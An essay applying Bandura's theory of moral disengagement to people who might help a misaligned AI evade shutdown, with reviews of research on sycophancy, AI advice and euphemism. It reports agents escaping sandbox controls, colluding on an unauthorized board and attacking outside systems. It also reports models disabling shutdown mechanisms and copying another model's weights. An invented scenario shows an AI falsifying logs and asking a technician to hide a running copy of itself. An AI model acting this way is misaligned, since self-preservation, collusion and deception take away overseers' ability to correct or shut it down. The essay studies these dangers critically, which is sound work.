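# Moral disengagement: how people justify helping harmful projects, and how to recognize, measure and reduce it

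## What moral disengagement is and how it bears on helping an AI

Moral disengagement is the psychologist Albert Bandura's name for the ways people avoid condemning themselves for doing harm while keeping their moral standards. They reinterpret what they are doing, how large their own part is, what results from it, or who suffers from it. For example, a soldier who thinks killing is wrong can kill without guilt once he sees himself as protecting his country. Bandura set out the idea in the 1980s as part of a general theory of how people regulate their own behavior, and later applied it to terrorism, executions, the arms trade and the tobacco industry.

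The same question now arises about people who help AI systems. Some AI systems have acted against the wishes of the companies that run them, and such a system could probably accomplish more with a person's help. People who help it will have reasons and may well believe them. Almost no one has studied such helpers directly. Psychologists have learned about moral disengagement from soldiers, prison guards, schoolchildren and employees, so any conclusion about people who help an AI is an inference from those cases.

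### How people switch off their own conscience

Bandura (1999), in *Moral Disengagement in the Perpetration of Inhumanities*, first describes how conscience ordinarily works. People adopt standards of right and wrong as they grow up. They then monitor their conduct and its circumstances, judge their conduct against those standards, and respond with self-respect when they meet them and self-condemnation when they don't. Bandura calls these responses self-sanctions. Much of their effect comes before people act, because they anticipate how they would feel. A cashier who thinks of pocketing a banknote while nobody is watching foresees how she would feel about herself that evening, and puts the note in the till.

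Self-sanctions, however, work only when something activates them. A person who does not see an act as wrong, or does not see it as his own, sees no reason to condemn himself. This is why two people with the same standards can behave very differently, and why one person can be scrupulous at home and ruthless at work. In support, Bandura cites an unpublished study by Elliott and Rhinehart, which found that adolescents who broke the law more did not necessarily hold different moral values in the abstract, but disengaged those values more easily. If that is right, people's stated moral beliefs are a poor guide to what they will do.

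People can interrupt the process at four points. They can reinterpret the conduct so that it no longer looks immoral, play down their own agency (their part in causing the harm), ignore or dispute the consequences, or change how they regard the victims. Bandura places eight mechanisms at these four points.

| Point | Mechanism | What the person does | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| The conduct | Moral justification | Presents harmful conduct as serving a worthy purpose | A soldier sees himself as saving humanity from subjugation |
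| The conduct | Euphemistic labeling | Names the conduct in words that hide the harm or the agent | An officer calls dead civilians "collateral damage" |
| The conduct | Advantageous comparison | Sets the conduct beside something worse | Supporters of a lawless politician point to the offenses of earlier governments |
| One's own agency | Displacement of responsibility | Treats an authority, or whoever gave the instruction, as the one who acted | Nazi camp commandants said they were carrying out orders |
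| One's own agency | Diffusion of responsibility | Feels less responsible because many people contribute | A committee member shrugs off a decision that the whole committee took |
| The consequences | Distortion of consequences | Ignores, minimizes or disbelieves the harm | Tobacco companies disputed for years that smoking is a major cause of lung cancer |
| The victims | Dehumanization | Denies people human qualities, or the worth that goes with them | Greek torturers called their victims "worms" |
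| The victims | Attribution of blame | Holds victims or circumstances responsible | An attacker says that the other side provoked him |

Bandura considers the three mechanisms that work on the conduct to be the most powerful when people combine them. His account suggests that the other five can at best remove guilt, although he allows that blaming the victim can also make a person feel righteous. Someone who comes to see a harmful act as a duty stops feeling guilty and gains self-respect from doing it well, so his concern for self-respect, which used to hold him back, now motivates him.

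In practice people combine the eight mechanisms. *Selective Moral Disengagement in the Exercise of Moral Agency* (Bandura, 2002) quotes the assassin of the Israeli prime minister Yitzhak Rabin. He used moral justification when he cited a rabbinical decree against those who hand over their people and land to the enemy, and he spread the responsibility over millions when he said that "the finger of this whole nation" had pulled the trigger along with his own. Most of the mechanisms plausibly involve reasoning, as the lecture note *Moral Disengagement* points out, so a person who has disengaged may sound thoughtful. People also differ in how readily they disengage, and *Mechanisms of Moral Disengagement in the Exercise of Moral Agency* (Bandura, Barbaranelli and colleagues, 1996) used a questionnaire to measure this in schoolchildren.

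### The arms dealer and his respectable helpers

Bandura's best example of someone who helps harmful projects is Frank Terpil, an American who lost his standing at the Central Intelligence Agency and became an arms dealer. Terpil sold weapons and assassination equipment to despots, and torture equipment to Idi Amin, the president of Uganda. Bandura worked from a 1982 documentary in which Terpil talks about his trade.

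Terpil's statements show several of the mechanisms. His firm was called Intercontinental Technology and served "consumer needs". He avoided finding out what his customers did with the goods: "I don't ever want to know that." He explained that a man who thought about consequences all the time would not be in the business. When the interviewer asked about Amin, Terpil compared himself with the employees of Dow Chemical, who had sold napalm. He supposed they felt no more responsible for its use than he did for the use of his equipment. He called himself "neutral, and commercial" about the torture chambers.

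Bandura found the number of other people the business needed more instructive. He writes that evil on this scale takes "a lot of good people" who each do a bit of it. Manufacturers made the weapons. Other firms bought them for legal sale, stored them, and obtained export and import licenses. Someone got false end-user certificates, the papers that state who will finally receive a shipment, so that arms could reach embargoed countries. Shippers moved the cargo, and in a later retelling Bandura adds the banks that laundered the money. Former diplomats and intelligence officers supplied contacts. Even the television program *60 Minutes* paid an intermediary $12,000 for an interview with Terpil after he had jumped bail, and its reporter pleaded innocence when a government attorney confronted him about it.

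The case is limited as evidence because Bandura quotes Terpil at length but none of the shippers, license brokers or bankers. His statement that they saw themselves as decent practitioners of their trade is therefore an inference from their position. Some may have known what they were doing and liked the money. Others may have had no reason to suspect harm, in which case they had nothing to disengage from. Terpil's dependence on other people is much harder to dispute. He could not have armed anyone alone, and most of the tasks he needed others to do look like ordinary office work when considered individually.

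### Small steps

Bandura thinks that justifications can turn a considerate person cruel, but only gradually. People begin with acts that they can tolerate with some discomfort. Repetition reduces the discomfort, which makes a slightly worse act possible. Eventually they do without much distress what they would once have found abhorrent, and they may not notice that they have changed.

His example is a prison guard who assisted at 126 executions by gas. The guard strapped the prisoner's legs to the chair, and this small share of the work let him say that he had never been the executioner. He received 35 dollars extra each time, which he called good money for "baby-sitting". He said the work never bothered him while he was doing it. At first he would think about it after he got home, but then the thoughts would go away, "And then, at last, it was just another job." In the model's terms, the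 guard's self-sanctions still operated in the early days, but only after the execution, when it was too late to affect what he had done.

The guard told this to a newspaper, looking back, and we can't tell from one man's memory whether his justifications quieted his conscience or he simply got used to the work. Experiments help a little. Welsh, Ordóñez and colleagues (2015), in *The Slippery Slope*, tested whether small offenses lead to larger ones, and found that moral disengagement can lower people's ethical standards over a series of gradually increasing offenses. *When Dishonesty Becomes the Default* (2025) lists gradual change, rewards for oneself and a sense of having suffered injustice among the things that earlier work has suggested make disengagement easier.

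Nils Köbis of VU Amsterdam and his colleagues found that corruption sometimes begins abruptly rather than building up gradually. In remarks reported by PsyPost, Köbis suggested that when opportunities come in quick succession, people may be reluctant to act corruptly over and over and prefer to take the larger benefit in a single act. Checking only people with a history of small favors will therefore miss some who start with a large one.

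### Helping an AI that its operator wants to shut down

A misaligned AI pursues aims that its makers and the public did not intend and would reject. A sympathizer is a person who is inclined to help an AI that they know, or have good reason to suspect, is misaligned. This definition excludes the many people whom such an AI simply deceives.

AI systems already act against their operators' intentions. In July 2026 the AI company OpenAI was testing how well its models could break into software. The models were supposed to work without internet access, but they got around the controls and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and parts of OpenAI's own research infrastructure. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the actions as misaligned with the assigned tasks and as ones "that no human directed". The research organization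 METR, which sent investigators to OpenAI's offices, reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents (copies of the models, each working on its own task) exchanged messages on a board that nobody had authorized, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Agents joined even though they recognized that it was outside their tasks.

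Their main purpose seems to have been to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked, which is far from a settled plan against humanity, and they did not need a human accomplice. But this was not an isolated case. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 incidents in which an agent took steps clearly against its user's intention.

In an invented case, a company runs an AI in a rented data center. Its engineers discover that the AI has been falsifying its activity logs and opening files without permission, and they order the data center to shut it down and delete every copy by morning. The technician on the night shift reads the order and the reasons for it. She has worked alongside this AI for a year and likes it. An hour later, it sends her a message asking her to leave one copy running on a spare machine, under the name of a routine backup job. She believes it is wrong to deceive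 the people she works for or to expose strangers to a danger they never agreed to. If she is still tempted to say yes, she is a sympathizer.

The parts of this story have real counterparts. Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026) reports an experiment in which AI models were given a task that would lead to another model being shut down if they did it faithfully. Nobody told them to prevent the shutdown, but some disabled the shutdown mechanism or copied the other model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) to a different server.

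AI agents also ask people for money. *AI Has Learned to Panhandle* (Tangermann, 2026) describes more than a dozen emails that agents seeking money sent to the magazine Futurism within six weeks. One agent wanted to earn its first 20 dollars and called looking for work "a survival mechanic", since every action used up its budget. A company had deployed these agents, and nothing shows that they were misaligned. Another agent wrote to the Oxford researcher Toby Ord and asked him to pay for its continued existence, according to Tom's Guide's *This isn't a Turing test scenario*. These reports show that AI agents make such requests, but not how often people agree or how they justify it to themselves when they do.

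The technician could tell herself any of eight things, three of which are about the act. In moral justification, she tells herself, "Something that may be able to suffer is about to die, and I can save it." In euphemistic labeling, she says, "I'm only keeping a backup," which is the name the AI proposed. In advantageous comparison, she thinks, "Humans have wiped out whole species, and one program on a spare machine is nothing next to that."

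She can make her own part seem smaller by displacing responsibility onto the AI: "It understands the situation better than I do, and it told me to do this." She can also diffuse responsibility among everyone involved: "Hundreds of people built this thing and kept it running. I only left one machine on."

She can say that nobody has ever shown that an idle copy hurts anyone, which is distortion of consequences if she says it to avoid thinking about why the engineers were alarmed. She can dehumanize the people the AI might harm by saying, "We're a greedy, violent species, and it would be no great loss if something better took over." She can also blame them by saying, "They built it, they used it, and they tried to kill it the first time it disobeyed, so whatever happens is their own fault," which is attribution of blame.

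None of these reasons is absurd, and some may be partly true, since the idle copy may do nothing. A reason counts as moral disengagement when it lets a person set aside a moral standard they still hold. The technician might equally help for money, out of fear, or from a sincere conviction that helping violates none of their standards.

Her situation also differs from Bandura's cases in two ways. The guards and soldiers who displaced responsibility had the backing of a legitimate authority, whereas the technician's superiors have ordered the opposite of what she is considering, so the AI would have to replace them as the authority in her mind. The guard also had a man in the chair in front of him, while the technician sees no one who could come to harm, only a machine that she would leave on. Bandura observes that harming others is easier when their suffering is out of sight and far off in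 time. In her case, the suffering may be so far off that her self-sanctions never start, and she would then need very little justification to agree.

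## Moral justification, and justifications supplied by AI

The technician could tell herself that she is saving something that can suffer. If this moral justification motivates her, she will probably be a more determined helper than someone who merely feels excused.

### How harm becomes a source of pride

Bandura thinks people do not usually do harm until they have justified it to themselves as moral. In his view, such justification is how armies can quickly turn civilians into dedicated fighters without changing their personalities or moral standards.

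Suppose a clerk who values honesty forges records for his government. If he tells himself that his boss is responsible, he may feel no guilt, but he still thinks forgery is wrong and has no reason to do it well. If he comes to believe that the forgeries protect his country, he can take pride in a good one. He may stay late to improve it, even when nobody checks his work.

The clerk's pride shows why Bandura ranks the three mechanisms that change how people see the conduct above the rest. People who displace or diffuse responsibility still see the act as wrong, but feel less responsible for it. Bandura adds that functionaries who see a high purpose in harmful work try hard to become good at it. He bases the ranking on his theory, though, not on an experiment comparing the groups of mechanisms.

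Admirable conduct has the same motive, which makes such people harder to judge. Bandura also describes a "proactive" morality, in which people base their self-respect on humane convictions and make heavy sacrifices to act on them. Someone who hides refugees from a murderous government lies to officials, breaks the law and may be proud of it. So neither pride nor sacrifice shows that a justification is false.

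In Bandura's examples, the worthy purpose that people use to justify harm usually comes from a religion, a nation or an ideology, and many people share it. A chatbot can, in seconds, write a single person a justification for whatever they have just done.

### Chatbots that tell people they were right

Someone asked online whether it was okay that they had hung their trash on a tree in a park with no trash cans. The most popular human answer was that visitors to such a park are supposed to take their trash home. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, called the intention to clean up "commendable" and the lack of bins unfortunate, The Decoder reports. Its answer gave the person a moral justification for littering and shifted blame to the park.

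The case comes from a large study of sycophancy, the tendency of AI models to agree with, flatter or validate their users too much. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, gave 11 models more than 11,000 descriptions of actions people had taken or were considering. They counted how often each model explicitly endorsed the action, leaving out answers that took no side. On average, the models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did.

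That figure seems to be a gap in percentage points. One set of descriptions was 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum whose members had voted that the writer was in the wrong. The human approval rate for those posts was therefore zero, while the models approved in 51% of cases. Another set described harmful actions, such as pasting a former supervisor's signature onto a document, and the models endorsed 47% of them.

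Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In two, participants imagined being the person at fault in a dispute and read a reply that affirmed or criticized what they had done. In the third, 800 people recalled a conflict from their own lives and discussed it with an affirming or a critical chatbot over eight rounds.

People who received affirming replies felt more strongly that they had been right, by 62% and 43% in the imagined disputes and by 25% in the real ones, where the difference was about one point on a seven-point scale. They were also less willing to apologize or change their behavior, by 28%, 21% and 10% respectively. When participants wrote to the other person, 75% of those who had received criticism apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received affirmation.

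The affirming replies mentioned the other person's point of view less often, which may partly explain the effect, since it is easier to feel justified when nobody brings up the person you hurt. Participants also described the affirming models as "objective" or "fair", and in one experiment the people who thought their adviser was objective were influenced more.

The experiments compared affirmation with criticism and had no neutral condition, so we can't tell how much of the gap came from affirmation making people surer of themselves and how much from criticism making them humbler. Cheng and colleagues found that readers often took neutral replies as quiet approval.

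Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) make this objection in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, and their experiment included people who talked to no AI. Each of the 1,510 participants made ten decisions from a set of thirty, most with real money at stake. Several were moral, such as how much of three dollars to send to a stranger. Participants first said which way they were leaning. Then they either decided at once, talked to an ordinary chatbot for a few minutes, or talked to one instructed to make them feel confident in their leaning.

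The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic by the researchers' measure, since 62% of the considerations it raised favored the participant's leaning. Yet it moved people away from that leaning. After a chat, the choices of people who had leaned in opposite directions were about a fifth of a standard deviation closer together than without one. Of 249 researchers surveyed by Conlon and Schwardmann, 82% had predicted the opposite. The effect did not differ significantly between moral decisions and the rest. Conlon and Schwardmann's explanation is that even a flattering chatbot mentions things people had overlooked.

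I don't think these findings contradict Cheng's as much as they seem to.

 

Cheng and colleagues studied people who had wronged someone, or imagined that they had, and who had a positive self-image to protect. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants had a few dollars at stake and no past wrong to justify. The second chatbot drew 77% of its considerations from the participant's own side, and people who talked to it decided much as if they had talked to nobody. The moderating effect thus depended on hearing the other side. An AI trying to get the technician's help would have a reason to leave the other side out.

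Newer models do not clearly flatter users less than older ones. Conlon and Schwardmann sent their opening messages to 54 other models and saw no clear trend over time. *The Granularity Gap* (2026) reports that the average sycophancy score of Google's Gemini models rose from 1.43 to 1.83 between two generations, then fell to 1.48 in the next. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026) reports a small improvement in Anthropic's own audits, from 1.77 for Claude Opus 5 to 1.60 for Opus 5.5 on a ten-point scale.

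Warning people doesn't seem to solve the problem either. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, had 2,610 people discuss real conflicts with a chatbot. Some saw a label saying it might validate them even when they were wrong. Those people trusted the chatbot less, but the label did not reliably reduce the chatbot's effect on how right they felt or how willing they were to make amends.

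### Advice as a way out of a dilemma

A flatterer approves of what someone already wants to do. But the technician may not know what she wants to do, in which case the AI's message would act as advice.

*ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl, 2025) tested how advice affects people's judgments of a famous dilemma. A runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone pushes a stranger off a bridge into its path, killing the stranger. The 1,269 participants read a short exchange in which an adviser recommended either sacrificing one person to save five or not doing so. Half of the exchanges included an argument for the recommendation. The researchers attributed the advice either to ChatGPT or to an unnamed "moral advisor". Participants then judged whether pushing the stranger was right.

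| Adviser | Recommendation | Approved of pushing, with an argument | Approved of pushing, without an argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Sacrifice one | 70% | 77% |
| ChatGPT | Do not | 27% | 23% |
| Moral advisor | Sacrifice one | 75% | 78% |
| Moral advisor | Do not | 18% | 19% |

The recommendation had a large effect, which was almost the same with or without an argument. If people had followed the advice because the reasoning convinced them, removing the reasoning should have weakened the effect. Krügel and colleagues conclude that advice relieves people of a burden. Choosing between the two bad options in a dilemma is distressing, and a recommendation from anyone lets a person stop deliberating.

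The participants' ratings support this. They found advice with an argument more plausible than advice without one, but did not follow it more often. Among those who followed reasoned advice, people who thought it came from ChatGPT gave their adviser less moral authority than the others did, but rated the same words as more plausible (4.31 against 3.79 on a scale from 0 to 6). Krügel and colleagues think that these people accepted the advice first and looked for a reason afterwards, and that they settled on its plausibility because they could not attribute moral authority to a chatbot.

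This is a plausible reading, but the researchers inferred the relief from these patterns and did not measure distress. Removing the argument also didn't remove every reason, because the phrase "sacrifice one person to save five" already contains the main argument for doing it. The experiment had no group without advice, so it shows the difference between the effects of the two recommendations but not the effect of either one.

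*Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (2026) describes an experiment with a control group. Some participants talked to a chatbot built on duties, which treats certain acts as wrong whatever they achieve, and others to a utilitarian one, which judges acts by the total good they produce. Each chatbot moved people toward its principles by roughly 0.7 to 0.8 standard deviations. However, the utilitarian chatbot did not significantly weaken people's attachment to duties. The people who used it gained a way to justify harmful means but kept the rule against them, and moral disengagement requires both.

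If Krügel and colleagues are right that people follow advice because it relieves them of a hard choice, the AI in the data center would not need a brilliant argument. The technician has until morning to decide, both options trouble her, and the AI has told her which one to take.

### Five minutes of conversation, two weeks later

*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) reports changes in moral judgments that lasted two weeks. The 53 participants, recruited at the University of Hong Kong, rated how immoral eight acts were on a scale from 1 to 9. In one, a manager promoted a relative who performed badly. After rating four of the acts, participants discussed them with a chatbot for five minutes each. After rating the other four, they chatted about neutral topics such as cats and dogs. Then they rated each act again, and 47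 of them did so once more two weeks later.

The chatbot had secret instructions to argue toward the middle of the scale. When someone's rating was above 5, it argued for leniency by citing the wrongdoer's motives, the pressure he was under and the chance of undoing the damage. When the rating was below 5, it stressed the harm. Among the 47 who returned, high ratings fell from 7.48 to 6.98 right after the conversation and stood at 6.81 two weeks later. For the 26 people who also had low ratings, their low ratings rose from 3.19 to 4.44 and then to 4.67. Average ratings of acts that nobody had discussed hardly changed.

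This design makes it easy to mistake regression to the mean for an effect of the chatbot. People's ratings vary a little from day to day, so an unusually high rating is likely to be lower the next time, and an unusually low one higher, even without a chatbot. Because the chatbot always argued for a rating closer to the middle, regression would move ratings in the same direction as its arguments. The stable average for the undiscussed acts doesn't rule this out, since falls in high ratings and rises in low ones could offset each other.

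Teng and colleagues reply to this in their supplement. They split the undiscussed acts into those rated above 5 and those rated below 5, and compared each group with the matching discussed acts. Only the ratings of the discussed acts moved over the few minutes of the session. This is good evidence that the conversations had an immediate effect, although some of that effect may have come from thinking about the act for five minutes rather than from the chatbot's arguments.

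Their reply is weaker for the two weeks that followed. The high ratings of undiscussed acts then fell as well, which the researchers attribute to regression, while the ratings of discussed acts held steady. They take this as a sign that the persuasion lasted. But if one group holds steady while the other falls toward it, the difference between them shrinks. Suppose both groups start at 7.5, the chatbot lowers one to 7, and regression later lowers the other to 7 too. The chatbot's effect would then be gone. Teng and colleagues do not report the total change from the first rating to the last in both groups, which would settle the question. A lasting effect toward leniency, the direction that matters for excusing harm, therefore remains unproven.

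Participants also judged strangers rather than themselves. The chatbot's arguments for leniency did not significantly reduce the punishment they thought the wrongdoer deserved.

### When people act on what an AI tells them

A person can call an act acceptable and still not do it, so experiments that measure conduct are stronger evidence than those that measure opinions. In *Corrupted by Algorithms?*, Leib, Köbis and colleagues (2023) had 1,817 people roll a die in private and report the number. Higher numbers paid more, from £0.50 for a one to £3 for a six, although only one participant in ten received the money. Nobody could identify individual liars, but honest reports average 3.5, so a higher average shows that some people in a group lied.

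Before reporting, most participants read a short piece of advice that encouraged either honesty or lying. Other people had written some of it, and GPT-J, a small language model by today's standards, had generated the rest. The average report was 3.98 without advice, 4.59 after AI advice to lie, and 4.00 after AI advice to be honest. Human advice had nearly the same effects. Telling participants that the advice came from an AI made no difference.

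Advice therefore changed behavior only when it encouraged lying. Leib and colleagues suggest that encouragement to break a rule lets people profit while keeping their moral image of themselves, which is close to what Bandura means by moral justification. Participants who had read advice to lie rated lying as more justifiable (41 out of 100) than those who had read advice to be honest (28). But they gave these ratings after reporting their number, so some liars may have been excusing what they had already done. Participants held themselves mostly responsible, whether the adviser was a person or an AI, so they seem to have used the advice more as permission than as a way to shift blame. Having a machine do the cheating is a different case, because it raises the question of who acted.

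Advice can also lead other people to excuse someone's behavior. In *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (Leib, Köbis and Soraperra, 2025), observers could pay to punish people who had behaved selfishly. They punished less when the person had received selfish advice, and more when the person had ignored advice to be generous. They held people more responsible for following an AI's advice than a human's, but did not punish them more. The technician could therefore expect some leniency if she said that the AI had persuaded her.

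In the largest behavioral study, *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) instructed AI models to persuade British adults to sign real petitions on causes such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. Signing meant entering a name and email address on a separate website. In the second of two experiments, people who had talked with the persuading AI were 19.7 percentage points more likely to sign than people who had talked with an AI about a neutral topic.

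The models that changed opinions most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. Giving people facts about the issue was among the best ways to change their opinion but the least effective of eight ways to get them to sign, although it still raised signing by 16 points. Asking for gradually larger commitments raised it by nearly 21 points. Further analysis suggested that opinions changed mainly among people who did not support the cause, while signing increased mainly among those who already did. If that holds for riskier acts, an AI looking for helpers would do better to get sympathizers to act than to change critics' minds. But signing a petition is legal and takes a minute, and these causes are respectable, so it is unknown whether similar methods could lead someone to deceive an employer.

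In the 2026 paper *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations but neither changes incentivised behaviour*, live advice from an AI or a person made no difference to how participants split a £97 lottery prize between themselves and a charity. Advice may have had an effect in the die-rolling and petition experiments because it pushed people in a chosen direction. None of these experiments gave people a purpose as grand as helping AI take humanity's place.

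### Would she accept it from an opponent?

Bandura observes that each side in a violent conflict sanctifies its own acts and calls the other side's barbaric. This suggests checking a moral justification by asking whether the speaker would accept the same reason from someone whose cause they dislike.

We have to restate the technician's reason as a rule that anyone could use. Her rule would be roughly that a person may deceive their employer and put strangers at risk, without asking them, to prevent a possible death. Suppose a colleague on the day shift is convinced that medical AI will kill patients. He secretly deletes a model that a hospital relies on, disguises the deletion as routine maintenance, and says that lives were at stake. If she answers that he should have raised the alarm openly and had no right to risk other people's safety, she is exempting herself from a standard she applies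 to him, which is a sign of moral disengagement. If she thinks he acted well, she may sincerely believe in the rule, even though it would alarm her employer.

It also helps to imagine the same plea coming from a different AI, one that a gang had used to defraud pensioners, with everything else unchanged. If her reason is that the AI might suffer, it applies to that model too. If she would delete that model without hesitation, her year of working with the first AI is probably influencing her more than the possibility that it can suffer.

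She may reply that the cases differ, and sometimes she will be right. For instance, her colleague destroys something that patients need, while she only leaves a machine running. But the difference should count only if she would have cared about it before she needed it, so it is better to ask her about the colleague first, without saying why. She should also answer without the AI's help, because it could easily write her a reason why her own case is special. The test can still give the wrong result, since a fanatic who applies a terrible rule to everyone will pass it and a muddled but harmless person may fail it.

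## Euphemism: words that make giving up control sound harmless

Unlike a moral justification, which gives people a reason to do something harmful, a euphemism renames the act so that it seems to need no reason. For example, the AI in the data center asks the technician to list its surviving copy as a routine backup job, which nobody would have to justify.

### Three kinds of euphemism

Bandura distinguishes three kinds of euphemism. The most familiar is sanitizing language. Soldiers say they "waste" people rather than kill them, and a government agency calls firing someone a "career alternative enhancement".

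Another kind of euphemism is the agentless sentence, which describes an event without mentioning the person who caused it, as in "the logs were deleted". Sometimes the sentence blames an object instead. Bandura quotes a driver who demolished a telephone pole and told the police that the pole "was approaching" and that it hit his car as he tried to swerve out of its way.

People can also borrow the jargon of a respectable activity. Members of Richard Nixon's administration called their criminal conspiracy a "game plan" and the conspirators "team players". The technician's "backup" is another example. Administrators make backups so that the owner of the data can restore it, but this owner wants every copy deleted, and this copy would be running rather than in storage.

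Jargon is hard to judge because it usually has an honest use. *Moral disengagement in psychiatric inpatient care for individuals who engage in self-injury*, a 2026 paper, gives the example of "observation". The term has a legitimate clinical meaning, but a patient may experience observation as intrusive supervision. According to the paper, this mismatch does not show that the staff meant to deceive anyone.

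### Do softer words change what people do?

Bandura cites a 1975 experiment by Edward Diener and colleagues. According to his summary, people behaved much more cruelly when assault had a harmless name than when it was called aggression, but he gives no figures for the size of the difference.

Capraro and Vanzo (2019), in *The power of moral words*, tested how labels affect people's choices about a small amount of real money. Each of 567 Americans could keep 50 cents or give all of it to a stranger. Everyone faced the same choice, but the researchers described it in six ways. 29.5% gave the money away when the options were to "steal" or "not steal" it, compared with only 5% when the options were to "boost" or "not boost" the other person.

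Four other words (take, demand, give and donate) fell in between, with no significant differences among them. The experiment therefore shows that a very harsh word can restrain people, but not that every slight softening of the wording changes what they do.

Most other experiments ask people to judge someone else's conduct. *Controlling the narrative* (Walker, Turpin and colleagues, 2021) reported four studies with 1,906 Americans, in which participants judged actions more favorably when they read a milder term. In an example from Kara-Yakoubian (2021), *Euphemistic language can sway opinions while avoiding the reputational costs*, some participants read that Emily worked at a "slaughterhouse" and others that she worked at a "meat processing plant".

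They also considered both kinds of description largely truthful, and trusted the people who used them more than they trusted liars. A manipulator therefore has good reason to prefer a euphemism to a lie, since a listener who notices the soft wording may still think the speaker honest.

More detail about an action reduced the effect of the wording but did not remove it. The technician has read why the engineers want the AI deleted, so the word "backup" should influence her less than it influences a colleague who sees only the name of the job. She also knows that the AI wants something from her, whereas Walker's participants knew nothing about the speaker.

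Soft wording might even earn trust among people who already sympathize with an AI. *The Effect of Strategic Language on Perceptions of Actions and Speakers* (Walker, 2023) found that American partisans trusted speakers who used their own side's terms more than speakers who described the same events neutrally. If sympathizers react the same way, they may see someone who uses plain words as hostile.

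Euphemisms make misconduct seem less serious, but the size of this effect varies. Gorodnicheva, Monahhova and colleagues (2026), in *Euphemisms modulate the neural processing of norm violations*, had 38 people read short stories about misconduct and rate its severity from 0 to 5. The average rating was 4.09 with plain words and 3.61 with euphemisms, a difference of about 0.9 standard deviations. People who enjoy thinking hard were no less affected, but a sample of 38 is too small to rule out a modest difference.

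One of the word pairs was "lie" and "conceal". A person can conceal something just by staying silent, so some readers may have pictured a milder act than lying. Much of the research has this problem, because a softer word often means something slightly different as well as sounding nicer.

*The Psychology of Framing* (Flusberg, Holmes and colleagues, 2024) cites a meta-analysis of moral judgment studies. Describing the same facts in positive or negative terms changed judgments by 0.5 standard deviations on average, or 0.22 after a correction for unpublished null results. The studies compared phrasings such as "saved" and "killed", not euphemisms in particular, but they suggest that the typical effect is small. It also tends to be weaker when people already have strong views. Some euphemisms don't work at all, as *"Special needs" is an ineffective euphemism* concludes about "special needs".

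### Leaving out the person who did it

Some of the best evidence is on agentless sentences, which leave out who acted. Fausey and Boroditsky (2010), in *How much for a transitive?*, gave 236 students a story about a restaurant fire. In one version, Mrs. Smith "toppled the candle", and in the other "the candle toppled". Students who read the first version blamed her more (4.83 against 4.01 on a seven-point scale) and thought she should pay more of the $1,500 damage ($935 against $689). Both differences were about half a standard deviation.

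The wording still affected blame when people watched the event on video. Another 589 people read about the 2004 Super Bowl show in which Justin Timberlake exposed Janet Jackson's breast, and many of them also watched the video. Those who read that he tore her costume assigned him 39% of the blame, compared with 30% among those who read that the costume tore.

In *Preregistered direct replication of the linguistic frame effect on perceived blame*, Tonković, Vlašiček and Dumančić (2022) repeated the restaurant experiments and confirmed the results in English. In Croatian, they found a smaller effect on blame and no effect on the payment, so the effect may depend on how a language normally describes accidents.

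A sentence can also present an AI as the one who acts. *Agentive linguistic framing affects responsibility assignments toward AIs and their creators* tested this in a 2025 experiment with 122 students, who read about a medical AI that gave dangerous advice. In one version "Dr. A.I. made an error", and in the other the AI was described as the company's product. In a statistical model, readers held the company less responsible with the first wording. But the company's average responsibility score was slightly higher with that wording (72 out of 100, compared with 69), so this is weak evidence.

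### The vocabulary of ceding control

*The Memetics of AI Successionism*, an October 2025 essay, collects statements that make AI replacing humanity seem good or inevitable. Its author opposes that view.

Richard Sutton, a computer scientist known for his work on reinforcement learning, compares AI systems to children: "We guide them, teach them, but ultimately, they grow into their own beings." The comparison makes losing control sound natural. But a grown child is one adult among many and has to obey the same laws as everyone else, whereas an uncontrolled AI might be much more powerful than the people around it.

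Matthew Barnett, Tamay Besiroglu and Ege Erdil, who founded a company that aims to automate work, write that "the only real choice is whether to hasten this technological revolution ourselves" or wait for others to start it. This leaves out the option of not going ahead. They are writing about technological change, though, not about obeying an AI, and "revolution" is not a soft word.

A manifesto published under the name Beff Jezos uses the language of physics to claim that "the universe exponentially favors" futures in which matter captures more energy, and it asks people to help this process along. This wording attributes the action to the universe instead of the people who build AI, much as the telephone pole example attributes it to the pole instead of the driver.

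Some of these words come from AI systems. According to the essay, the characters that chatbots adopt tend to talk about "partnership" with humans rather than replacement. The essay doesn't quote or count any such conversations, so it's unclear how common this is.

The author also uses "handover" for a step that a much wiser humanity might choose after reflection, and contrasts this with a handover to "moloch", a nickname for destructive competition that nobody controls. The same word thus covers both a careful decision and a disaster, and readers can tell which is meant only from the added details.

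| Wording | Who decides? | Who loses power? | Can people undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Handover" | Someone, but the word doesn't identify them | Whoever hands over, and perhaps others who had no say | Not stated |
| "Partnership" | Both sides, apparently | Nobody, apparently | Partners can usually leave, but an AI might not allow it |
| "They grow into their own beings" | Nobody, since growing up just happens | Only the "parents" | No, but nobody expects to undo growing up |
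| "The only real choice" | Whoever acts first | Not stated | Not stated |
| "The universe favors" | The universe | Not stated | No, since it is a law of nature |

Other gentle words leave out the same information. "Transition" doesn't specify who gives up power or who receives it. "Letting go" suggests that the people losing power chose to give it up, although employers also speak of "letting go" workers who had no choice.

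### Rewriting the sentence

You can test whether a soft word is making an act easier to accept by rewriting the sentence to state who does what, whom it affects and whether anyone can reverse it, and then asking the speaker whether they still agree.

Sutton's comparison could be restated as: "AI companies should train AI systems and then stop controlling them. Everyone else would have to live with the results, including people who never agreed to this. If the systems turned out to be dangerous, people might not be able to regain control."

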